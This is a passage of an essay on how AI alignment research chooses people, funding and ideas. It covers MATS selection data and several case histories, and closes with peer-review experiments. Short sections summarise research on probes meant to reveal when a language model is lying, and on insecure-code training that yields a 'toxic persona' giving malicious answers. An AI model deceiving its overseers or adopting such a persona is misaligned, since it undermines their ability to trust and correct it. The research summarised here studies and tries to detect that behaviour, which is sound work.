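The fellowship works as a long trial. An interviewer sees a candidate for a few hours, while a mentor can spend four months watching how a fellow handles a failed experiment and responds to criticism. This gives the mentor much better evidence, especially of how someone responds to objections, but few people get the chance to provide it. Fellows must be able to work full-time and already have the right to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. They choose from projects that Anthropic's mentors propose, though they help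 to shape them. The programme is therefore a better fit for a capable newcomer who will work on an existing agenda than for a theorist with a new one.

Anthropic says in its general hiring guidance, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that about half its technical staff had no previous machine learning experience and about half have PhDs. It tells applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their résumé. Technical interviews include live coding. Rejected candidates must normally wait 12 months to apply again. They get no feedback, so they may not learn whether they were rejected because of their skill, their judgement or an interviewer's dislike of their ideas.

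### Whether work samples let in people without credentials

Many people in the field hope that tests and work samples will help applicants who lack the usual degrees or contacts. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes 14 applicants in the summer 2026 round who reached the mentors by a special route because they had done well on a coding test. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced in the normal way. The groups are tiny, though a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 25.

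The research-taste test, in which applicants assess a hypothetical line of research, also seems to identify people whom the central score would miss. Among the 393 people who took it, results had almost no correlation with the central score (0.03), according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*. Mentors ranked 47 per cent of those with the top grade on the test and 12 per cent of those with the lowest. The correlation between the two scores would probably be higher among all applicants, because most people who took the test already had fairly high central scores.

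In three earlier rounds of MATS, applicants with higher coding test scores were more likely to be admitted, but their mentors did not rate them more highly afterwards. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports correlations of -0.11, -0.18 and 0.02 between scores and ratings, and treats this as significant evidence against using the test for screening. That conclusion may be too strong, because mentors rated only the people MATS admitted, and someone admitted with a weak coding score probably had another strength. Coding could therefore matter a great deal among all applicants and still show no link to ratings among fellows.

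Written applications were not much better at predicting performance. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, the information in them, including coding scores, accounted for between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the round. Each figure comes from fewer than 70 fellows, and the higher ones probably overstate how well applications predict ratings, because a model with several predictors easily overfits a small sample.

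LLMs have weakened some tests that applicants take unsupervised. MATS flagged 24 people for misusing AI on the research-taste test, and their average score matched that of the top grade. Mentors ranked only three of them. University departments have a similar problem when they judge a candidate's papers. In November 2026 a group of theory faculty urged hiring committees to judge candidates on a few works and on how well the candidates understand them, as Lance Fortnow described in *How Will We Judge?*. Alignment employers could easily do the same. They would learn more about a conceptual researcher by discussing one essay with them than from a long list of essays that an LLM may have written.

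Some people without the usual background do get in. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an applicant with no machine-learning experience on their résumé who won a place with OpenAI's safety team in the autumn 2026 round. That account and Anthropic's staff figures show that credentials are not essential, but they do not show that work samples made the difference. MATS's comparisons do not sort the test-takers by degree or publications. The analyses also found that an applicant's publication record was the most consistent signal across rounds.

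The claim about work samples therefore seems true for people who can already code or assess an experiment but whose résumés understate their ability. It is doubtful for people with unusual ideas, because examiners grade a research-taste test against their own idea of good research and may mark down an applicant who rejects that idea.

### Who pays for alignment research

A researcher with no mentor or employer can apply for a grant. The Long-Term Future Fund makes many of its grants to individuals. Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is a much larger funder. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds outside researchers, including some from fields such as complexity theory and economics.

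Coefficient Giving had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.) *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a broader dataset that one LessWrong writer compiled from public records, lists about $764 million in individual grants to AI safety up to June 2026. That includes $159 million from the UK AI Security Institute and $74 million from ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. By this count, governments overtook philanthropists as the main source of grants in about 2023.

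New public funders could help outsiders, because a civil servant or academic panel may judge an application differently from a philanthropist who has followed the field for years. But the funding totals include large government programmes, such as the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute, and an independent researcher could not have applied for all of that money. The dataset also leaves out what laboratories spend on their own staff, which probably explains why it shows only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, one of the most active areas of alignment research.

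The dataset records grants but not applications, so it can't show how often these funders rejected unusual proposals or whether they reserved money for them. It does show that theorists can lose support when a field's interests change. As language models improved, donors stopped finding work on idealised agents persuasive, since that work does not depend on how an AI system is built. The dataset's last event for this work is from 2024, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of it began, turned to communications and policy.

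In 2026 MATS began to offer longer support to researchers with their own plans. Its Residency gives them 6 to 24 months to pursue an ambitious agenda, according to *Applications for the 2027 Winter intake open on August 25th, 2026*. MATS staff review the applications, consult outside advisers when needed, and invite shortlisted people to an interview or a paid work test. The first residents start in early 2027, so it is too soon to know whether the programme will choose people whose agendas its advisers think are wrong.

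Well-known researchers who disagree with the main approaches can also start an organisation, and can seek far more money for it than an unknown theorist with the same criticism could. Clark reports in *Import AI 461* that members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team joined researchers from Timaeus, a theory group, to found a nonprofit called Sequent. Its founders think the laboratories' methods are mostly reactive and unlikely to give enough confidence that a superintelligent system is safe. They hope to raise $100 million to $150 million for a range of neglected approaches.

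### A small field whose members know one another

The best-known academic study of these connections is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* by Ahmed and colleagues (2024). They examined how people in AI safety recruit members and produce knowledge through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that several overlapping communities, including effective altruists and people who study threats to human survival, have merged into one community with shared values and ways of establishing what is true. On this account, recruitment and research reinforce each other. A student might join a reading group, find the forums, take a job at an AI company, and then read and discuss research on the same forums.

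Ahmed and colleagues aimed to describe this culture in detail, not to measure how often its members agree. Their account helps explain how a newcomer could absorb a set of views while learning technical skills. It doesn't show that reviewers reject people who hold other views, or that the community is more close-knit than others of its size.

Individual careers show the overlap. Ryan Kidd runs MATS, advises five other organisations that support people or projects in the field, and gives out grants through the funding platform Manifund, according to a short MATS biography. Nina Panickssery was a MATS fellow under Evan Hubinger in 2023, then joined Anthropic and became a MATS mentor, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. Anthropic also lists her as a possible mentor for its own fellows. Another former MATS fellow helps to assess applications at the Long-Term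 Future Fund. Because of these overlapping roles, which are not improper, someone who impresses or annoys one of these people may become known to several programmes and funders at once.

The forum post *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* argues that technical organisations have too few senior people to train many juniors, so they look for candidates who need little supervision. The best evidence that a candidate can work this way is having worked with them, or an endorsement from a trusted colleague, so employers rely on personal contacts.

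People who defend the close network make a similar argument. Transformer quotes Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing members for a new team, as saying that hiring someone he already knew was "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger. Others argue that ordinary academic review is too slow for AI. According to the article, close ties are unsurprising in a small field that had little outside support for years, and academics often marry one another too.

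A trusted reference saves an employer time and is harder to fake than a polished essay, so people have good reasons to use their contacts. But this puts strangers at a disadvantage to people who could afford to move to Berkeley or London and meet the right colleagues.

### Does one refusal predict the next?

If one mentor, funder or laboratory rejects a good applicant, another may still accept them, but only if they don't all hold the same opinions. MATS's data show both shared opinions and real disagreement.

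MATS asked applicants to order a list of AI risks and scored how closely each answer matched a reference ordering. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, mentors later ranked 15.1 per cent of the applicants in the top fifth for agreement and 3.8 per cent of those in the bottom fifth. The score was not part of the central formula. The difference may partly reflect knowledge, since someone who has read nothing about the field would probably order the risks badly. But a well-read sceptic would also get a low score, and if other funders and employers use a similar question, would do badly with them too.

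References are another way for fellowships, funders and laboratories to share opinions of applicants. In MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6 per cent of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2 per cent of other applicants. People with such referees may be better prepared, but among fellows in an earlier round, those with an AI safety referee averaged 7.65 out of 10 in their mentors' ratings, against 7.31 for the rest. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that the type of reference added nothing to what central reviewers had learned from the application, but the test covered only 59 fellows, so it could have missed a modest effect.

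Mentors still disagreed about which people they wanted. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the central score with how 25 mentors or teams of mentors ranked their applicants. The correlations ran from -0.60 to 0.88, though some of that spread is due to chance, because several lists had only five names. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* shows clearer differences. Mentors in interpretability strongly favoured mathematical ability, while those in AI control and oversight gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills. An applicant who fails with one group may therefore suit another. But mentors who want different skills may still hold the same opinions about AI, so these differences are less help to an applicant whose theory is unusual than to one whose skills are.

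Neel Nanda, who selects his MATS fellows by a separate process, provided a more direct test. Fourteen of his trainees had failed MATS's central stage, and eight of them ended up on a mentor's list, mostly through Nanda's process. His method found promise in people the central score had rejected, as an independent selection process sometimes should.

The figures in MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* allow a rough estimate of how many applicants mentors would have ranked if the central stage had not rejected them. Some applicants with low central scores still reached mentors, who ranked about 5 per cent of those in the lowest fifth and between 9 and 10 per cent of those in the next two fifths. If mentors had ranked the rejected applicants in each fifth at the same rates, they would have ranked about 80 more people on the empirical track, on top of the 147 they did rank.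 The true number is probably lower, since many low scorers presumably got through because of other strengths. MATS also had no places for 80 more people. Even so, the central stage probably removed dozens of people whom at least one mentor would have wanted.

Applying again is often worthwhile. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that mentors ranked 15.2 per cent of returning applicants for summer 2026, compared with 6.2 per cent of first-time applicants. Returning applicants made up about a quarter of the pool but nearly half of everyone ranked. They did better partly because people who came close the first time are more likely to apply again.

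Within MATS, one refusal does not reliably predict the next. It is unknown whether a refusal from MATS predicts one from Anthropic or a funder, because those organisations do not appear to have compared their lists of applicants. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose fellows together for one part of MATS, using a single five-hour take-home exercise, according to MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* Someone who has a bad day on that exercise may lose the chance to work with either laboratory's mentors in that round.

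The large organisations disagree about research priorities more than the complaint about shared opinions suggests. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability misguided and blamed it on Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its own interpretability work, according to the publication Transformer. But most of these organisations agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so an applicant who doubts that will find fewer independent judges than one who only prefers a different technical approach.

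MATS could test part of this with data it already has on which mentors each person applied to and which of those mentors ranked them. It could use the ratio that Bommasani and colleagues propose to check whether more applicants are rejected by every mentor than would be if mentors decided independently.

### The people who were turned away

No fellowship, funder or laboratory in the field appears to publish what happened to the people it rejected. When MATS accepted about 15 per cent of applicants, Kidd commented that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers who could not find a better option. MATS now makes offers to fewer than 6 per cent. Some rejected applicants presumably find other routes into alignment research, and others take jobs elsewhere and never return to it.

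MATS could follow up its rejected applicants with fairly little effort. In 2028, it could ask the 615 people who reached its mentors in summer 2026 but appeared on no mentor's list what they had worked on since. It could also compare applicants who fell just below the cut-off on the central score with those just above it. The two groups would have been almost equally promising when they applied, so any large difference in their later work would mostly reflect the chance to be seen by a mentor. If the rejected group did just as well, applicants could take a refusal less seriously, and MATS would have reason to doubt how much its selection achieves.

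## Outsider ideas in alignment followed from first post to verdict

Ideas are easier to follow than rejected applicants because they leave a trail of posts, reviews, experiments and citations. Four of the five ideas here came from people outside universities or outside alignment's main groups. The fifth, contrast-consistent search, came from a respected university group and then failed a test, which helps show how much outsider status explains.

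### MIRI and its twelve reviewers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, under another name, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Yudkowsky soon concluded that greater intelligence would not bring greater morality, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to alignment. From 2013 its researchers concentrated on *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions. They had little contact with mainstream academia, and many AI researchers dismissed them.

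In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. Its staff found the research hard to judge, so they asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. They recruited twelve reviewers: seven computer science professors, a graduate student and four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei). A programme officer also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda might make AI safer.

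*Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), published by the funder, Open Philanthropy, shows how far the reviewers disagreed. One paper described a proof-checking program that could reason about its own proofs. The outside reviewer thought only about 20 people in the world could begin such a project immediately, and called the results an important milestone. One adviser also found the work impressive but was "really unexcited about this as safety research", because they expected AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb.

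Another paper was about making predictions when the right answers arrive after longer and longer delays. One outside reviewer estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results and a month or two to write them up correctly. The other thought a competent graduate student could derive them "in a day or two". The first reviewer listed nine related works, some of which MIRI had missed, while the second knew of no other paper on unbounded delays. The first also found errors in the main proof, and MIRI issued a correction that year. Despite their disagreements, neither reviewer thought the paper revealed much about good reasoning.

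Open Philanthropy concluded that most of MIRI's work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Its advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because few people were qualified to judge the agenda and partly because MIRI had drawn attention to the alignment problem early.

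MIRI's director had predicted much of this. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) includes forecasts made before the reviews, one of which gave an 8 per cent chance that an outside reviewer would rate the paper on delays as good. He had not expected anyone to find serious errors. MIRI had also said that, without time for much more discussion, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. That may have been true, but a crank could make the same excuse, and it meant that a bad review could not count against the work.

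Soares thought the paper on delays mattered mainly in combination with another of the reviewed papers. Each used a simple method to assign probabilities to mathematical claims, and the two methods seemed incompatible. Attempts to reconcile them led to *logical induction*, the one result of the five that outside reviewers did not see. Someone who has not calculated a distant digit of π should give it about a one in ten chance of being 7. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because logic already fixes the digit, so the probability that it is 7 must be 0 or 1. Logical induction allows it by treating probabilities as prices in an imaginary market where computer programs bet on mathematical claims. The algorithm sets the prices so that no efficient program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

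In 2017 a machine-learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding gave logical induction a very positive review. Open Philanthropy then granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. Its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical of the research, but it now thought there was a stronger case that MIRI's work had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the area by then, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

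Paying for the work without endorsing it was reasonable, but the evidence was weaker than the size of the increase suggests. The funder had already looked for an enthusiastic reviewer of this standing and found none, and someone who keeps looking may eventually find one even if the work is mediocre. The assessors were also not fully independent. *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity* criticised Open Philanthropy's disclosed personal ties and said that analysts should not share a house with the people they assess.

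MIRI later became better known for its warnings than for its mathematics. In 2020 its leaders said that an engineering programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed", though they did not say this of agent foundations. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research because it doubted that technical work would succeed in time. It closed its agent foundations team that year, according to *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* by abramdemski (2024), a member of the team. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. MIRI (2025) reported that it still supported a small amount of alignment research. Its fundraiser that winter raised $3.4 million of its $6 million target, including matching funds.

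### The logit lens

In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist posted *interpreting GPT* on LessWrong. It described a way to see a language model's predictions partway through its computation. At the time, moderators approved nearly every readable submission, a much lower bar than new authors face today. The post came with a notebook of code that readers could run.

A language model divides text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The version of GPT-2 that nostalgebraist examined represents each token as a list of 1,600 numbers and changes this list a little in each of 48 layers. After the last layer, it rescales the list ("norm"), multiplies it by a fixed matrix *W* to get a score for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities ("softmax"). The logit lens applies these final steps early, to the list *h*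 from a middle layer, which gives softmax(*W* · norm(*h*)).

Many of the middle layers gave sensible readings, though nothing guaranteed that they would. In one example, GPT-2 was given a sentence about GPT-3 and had to continue "an aut". Its top guess in the middle layers was "oreceptor", making "autoreceptor", and in later layers it was the correct "oregressive". Very early layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and the layers after that gave better guesses.

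Nostalgebraist warned that the lens showed only part of what the model was computing. The post also suggested, based on readings after the first layer that looked much more like the output, that GPT-2 discards its input almost at once. Two commenters proposed measuring similarity to the input directly. Nostalgebraist did so, found that some input tokens leave traces for many layers, and added the new plots to the post. The commenters could help only because the measurement was easy to repeat.

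Other researchers then found where the method fails. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that the logit lens gave implausible readings for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. One reason is that a model can represent the same thing differently in different layers, while the logit lens reads every layer as if it were the last. The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a separate translation for each layer. But it is trained to match the model's final output, so it can show the answer before the model has reached it, instead of the intermediate steps.

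In 2026 Anthropic's researchers introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calling it "a principled refinement of the logit lens". For each layer, they measured how a tiny change in the list of numbers would affect the final layer, at that token and later ones. Averaging the effects over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix *J*, and the reading becomes softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*)). *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the logit lens is the special case in which *J* leaves *h* unchanged. Because the average includes later tokens, the new lens can show concepts the model is using but isn't about to say. When Anthropic's researchers asked a model to count to five and introspect, it only counted, but the lens showed words such as "thoughts" and "halfway".

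Anthropic asked for a public review of this work. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reported that its author had replicated the core claims on Qwen, another company's model, and expected the Jacobian lens to be useful but limited in safety audits. But *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* found that the old lens beat the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. These models are much weaker than today's and may do little of the multi-step reasoning that the Jacobian lens is best at showing, so the two results may not conflict, but they do suggest that the improvement depends on the model.

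By 2026 the logit lens was a standard tool. *Week 1* of Northeastern University's interpretability course lists the blog post as required reading. Researchers also know the method's limits. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, used only readings from the last ten layers and did not treat them as direct evidence of cause. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the Jacobian lens is also limited, working mainly one token at a time and only within a certain range of layers.

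### "Simulators" and the study of personas

In September 2022 another pseudonymous writer, janus, posted the essay *Simulators* on LessWrong. Janus argued that a model trained only to predict text is like the laws of physics, which govern everything that happens but have no goals. Alignment researchers had usually imagined advanced AI as an agent with goals, an oracle that answers questions, or a tool, and janus thought such a model was none of these. The characters in its text, which janus called *simulacra*, may have goals, and the same model can produce an honest scientist in one conversation and a liar in the next. On this view, it may be a mistake to ask what the model itself wants.

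The essay contained no experiment. Readers voted for it because it made sense of behaviour they had seen, but that is weak evidence that it was right, since a good metaphor can do the same.

The essay clearly influenced *Role play with large language models* (Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, 2023), a paper in *Nature* that cited it and used its vocabulary. The paper also described a test that anyone can try, in which a person plays twenty questions with a model that says it has thought of an object. At the end, the player asks for the object, then regenerates the answer several times. The model may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies, which suggests that it never chose one. A model that reasons privately before it replies could write its choice down, so the test is less informative about some current systems.

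Other work resembles the essay, but no one can show that it owes the essay much. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, published three months after janus's post, the computer scientist Jacob Andreas argued that models learn to represent the beliefs and goals of the people who might have written a text. Andreas and janus were thinking about the same kind of system, so they could easily have reached similar views independently.

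Laboratory studies of *personas*, the characters a model can adopt, also grew out of other work. Researchers had found that training a model to write insecure code could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI traced much of this behaviour to an internal feature that they linked to a "toxic persona". Strengthening or weakening the feature changed how the model behaved. These findings fit janus's account well, but in Lakatos's terms the account accommodated the surprising effect of insecure code instead of predicting it.

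After a model was trained to act as an assistant, Anthropic researchers used the Jacobian lens to look inside it and saw the assistant's reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety, while the model was still reading the user's message. When the model played a different character, words such as "fictional" appeared internally. This may mean that one character keeps a special place even when the model is playing another, which we would not expect from a purely neutral simulator. *Simulators* has given researchers useful vocabulary and some questions to test, but its broadest claim remains a matter of interpretation.

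### Singular learning theory

The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe began developing singular learning theory for statistics in the late 1990s. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, and Jesse Hoogland, who had trained in physics, helped bring it into alignment research in 2022 and 2023. They thought it could explain how a network's abilities, and perhaps its aims, form during training.

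Textbook statistics often assumes that each setting of a model's parameters produces different predictions. The error around the best setting then looks like a bowl with a single lowest point. In a neural network, many settings can produce the same predictions, so the lowest error may lie along flat valleys that cross one another. Watanabe showed that the shape of these flat regions determines how complex the model effectively is. A flatter region counts as simpler because parameters there can vary more without increasing the error.

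In this theory, a learner trades accuracy against this kind of simplicity. Roughly, it favours the region with the lowest value of *nL* + *λ* log *n*, where *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the average error and *λ*, the *learning coefficient*, measures complexity. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a simple solution has an error of 0.10 and a *λ* of 5, while a complex one has an error of 0.09 and a *λ* of 25. With 10,000 examples, the totals are about 1,046 and 1,130, so the simple solution is favoured. With 40,000, they are about 4,053 and 3,865, so the complex one is favoured. The preference switches at about 20,000 examples.

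The hope for alignment is that such switches mark the points where a network learns something qualitatively new. If so, developers who tracked *λ* might notice a change that they would miss by looking at the error alone.

The tests so far give partial support. Edmund Lau and colleagues (2023) devised a practical way to estimate *λ* near a trained network's parameters. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) used this method on small language models and found that training fell into distinct stages. The models learned common pairs of tokens first, then longer phrases, and later a mechanism for continuing patterns from earlier in the text. The geometry can therefore track changes that researchers also see by other means. A more demanding test would be to predict an unwanted change in a large model before anyone noticed it in the model's behaviour.

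Critics doubt that the theory's mathematics applies to real training. Watanabe's results describe an idealised learner that weighs every possible setting of the parameters, while developers start with one setting and adjust it step by step. Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, objected that the theory does not explain why networks perform well on new data. Under the theory, learners prefer solutions with a low *λ*, but someone must still show that those solutions tend to match the real world.

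Supporters founded a research group, Timaeus, in 2023. In 2026 some of its members helped to start Sequent, a nonprofit, with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute. Sequent's founders want principled reasons to believe that good behaviour in training and tests will carry over to situations nobody can control. According to Clark, they aim to have 40 to 80 full-time employees within a couple of years, and may seek at least ten times their initial funding if the early work goes well. Learning theory is only one of the areas they highlight, along with game theory, personas and methods for overseeing systems more capable than people. They hope to combine learning theory with the study of personas to find out which features of a model can be adjusted through training. Sequent's founding shows that established researchers consider the theory worth pursuing, but larger tests are still needed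 to establish its value for alignment.

### Contrast-consistent search

In December 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues published *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, which looked for a way to find out what a model takes to be true even when its output differs. Burns was a doctoral student at Berkeley, and his co-authors included Jacob Steinhardt, who had helped to review MIRI's papers. The ICLR conference accepted the paper, and many alignment researchers were enthusiastic because a method that worked might reveal when a capable system was lying.

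Contrast-consistent search takes a yes-or-no question and makes two versions, one answered "yes" and the other "no". The researchers record the model's internal activity for each and train a simple *probe*, a formula that turns that activity into a probability that the answer is true. They train it without correct answers, using the fact that exactly one of the two versions should be true. If the probabilities are *p* and *q*, training minimises (*p* + *q* − 1)² + min(*p*, *q*)². The first part is zero when the probabilities add up to one, and the second keeps the probe from giving 50 per cent for everything.

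The probe was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers across six models and ten sets of questions. It also stayed accurate when the researchers prompted a model to answer wrongly.

A year later, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed why this wasn't enough in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. Their central proof takes only a few lines and works for any property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. A probe can give the "yes" version 1 and the "no" version 0 if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two numbers always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the probe gets a perfect score even though its outputs don't depend on which answer is true.

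They then showed that this happens in practice. When they added one of two irrelevant words at random to the end of each question, the probe often learned to detect the word. When they inserted the opinion of a character named Alice, it often learned what Alice thought. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann (2023) found a related weakness. Probes that did well on ordinary statements could fail when they added a "not".

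Accepting the paper was reasonable. It was credible even though its main promise failed, because it presented evidence, described its method exactly and made that method easy for others to test. Researchers still compare pairs of contrasting prompts, but they now need independent evidence that a probe has found a model's beliefs and not some other prominent feature.

### What made the ideas checkable

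The cases differ most in how much work an outsider had to do before getting useful evidence.

| Idea | What others could check | Work needed for a first check | Early support from established researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | The proofs, but not their relevance to real systems | Twelve reviewers and about 100 further hours | Some advisers, then one influential reviewer in 2017 |
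| Logit lens | Readings from a public model | Minutes, using the author's notebook | None needed to run it |
| *Simulators* | Some behaviour of characters in conversation | Minutes for the guessing game, but no agreed test of the main claim | Shanahan, a year later |
| Singular learning theory | The theorems, and whether *λ* tracks changes in training | Learning difficult mathematics, then training small models | Grew as experiments appeared |
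| Contrast-consistent search | Whether a probe finds truth or something else | Experiments on existing models | Steinhardt, a co-author |

Support from a known insider did not predict which ideas would hold up. Contrast-consistent search had it from the start, while the logit lens succeeded without it. Newcomers needed a sponsor much more when their idea was slow to check than when it took minutes to test, because few people would spend weeks on an unfamiliar theory without some sign that the effort was worthwhile. In MIRI's case, one respected reviewer helped change the size of its grant.

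A check that is easy to run also has to test the claim that matters. The first tests of contrast-consistent search were easy to run, but they compared its answers with the truth on ordinary questions, where the truth was the most prominent feature. The better test deliberately made another feature prominent. The logit lens needed less testing of this kind because nostalgebraist claimed less for it, and readers could find it useful without believing that it revealed everything the model was computing.

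### Long attention to work that nobody could test

Agent foundations is the clearest case of work that received sustained support even though its central claim never became testable. Mathematicians could check its theorems, but not whether the theorems would help anyone build a safe system. MIRI kept a team on it for about eleven years. Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI in 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2020 totaled about $14.6 million, including money from a partner donor, but the grants also paid for other work.

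Sceptics can point to the 2016 review, in which the advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, deep learning systems now settle famous open problems in mathematics, so the world looks much like that scenario.

Soares had already answered part of this. He did not expect future systems to work by logic, but he argued that if an ideal form of some kind of reasoning fails, a rough approximation will probably fail too, so researchers should understand the ideal first. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update defended conceptual work more broadly. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had developed original approaches to the core problem, and said that many of them shared the same assumptions. Late nineteenth-century physicists were stuck in a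 similar way until Einstein dropped their idea of absolute rest.

The defence is a good reason to fund a few people with different assumptions. It is a weaker reason to keep funding any particular group, because supporters of a failed programme could also say that its breakthrough had not arrived yet. MIRI has told donors that it wants to try unusual things without exhaustively justifying each one. That freedom can protect valuable work, but donors need some way to tell when a line of research has failed. Agent foundations research produced logical induction, a correct result that impressed at least one strong outsider. After that, a funder could reasonably have paid for a few more years of work and then asked for a result more directly relevant to real systems.

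### What five remembered cases leave out

All five ideas found readers, so this comparison has the same survivorship bias as the famous cases from other sciences. It cannot show how often checkable ideas are ignored or how often untestable ones are funded.

The verdicts also depend on the date of the comparison. In early 2023, contrast-consistent search would have looked like a success and singular learning theory like an obscure interest. Larger experiments could change the verdict on singular learning theory again.

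## Experiments on reviewers and open prize contests

Experiments on reviewers avoid some of the problems of case histories, because researchers can give the same work to different judges or change only the name on it. Almost all of these experiments come from established fields such as machine learning, medicine and finance. The closest equivalent in alignment is a few contests that anyone could enter.

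### Two committees and the same papers

In 2014 the NeurIPS chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, had two separate committees review about a tenth of the conference's submissions. Their paper *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9 per cent. In 2021 new chairs repeated the experiment without telling the reviewers that a second committee was reading the same work. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0 per cent.

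Those figures look low because both committees rejected most of the papers. Of the papers that one committee accepted in 2021, the other rejected 50.6 per cent. If the committees had accepted papers at random at the same rate, each would have rejected about 77 per cent of the other's choices, so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by much. Some of the disagreement was over borderline papers, and the rate falls to 16 per cent if those count as agreement. But in 24 cases each committee's reviewers agreed among themselves and the two committees still reached opposite decisions.

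Stricter selection made the results more arbitrary. One committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or other special mention, and the other picked 25, but the two committees agreed on only three. An alignment funder that can support only a few applicants should expect something similar, so the difference between the last person it funded and the first it turned down probably means little.

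Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a score is personal opinion. They treated each score as the sum of three parts: the paper's quality as all reviewers see it (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general generosity (0.24), and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper (1.27). After they corrected for generosity, about half of the remaining variation came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

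Seven years later they compared the reviewers' scores with the papers' citation counts. They found no correlation among the 414 accepted papers, though these all had fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers and found a weak correlation of 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were good at recognising weak papers but poor at recognising the best ones.

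They warned against treating agreement as the goal. Two committees that both accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. If reviewers make mistakes, it is better that they make different ones, so that no single type of paper always loses. In 2021 a paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9 per cent chance of being accepted by the other, so authors have some reason to try again elsewhere.

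### The name on the paper

Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002, wrote a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher at the same university. A journal editor then invited about 3,300 people to review it. Some saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw neither. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) covers the 534 reports they returned. Its main comparison uses the 313 from reviewers whose invitation named no author, so that the name could not affect who agreed to review.

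| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.3% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| None | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Smith | 22.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |

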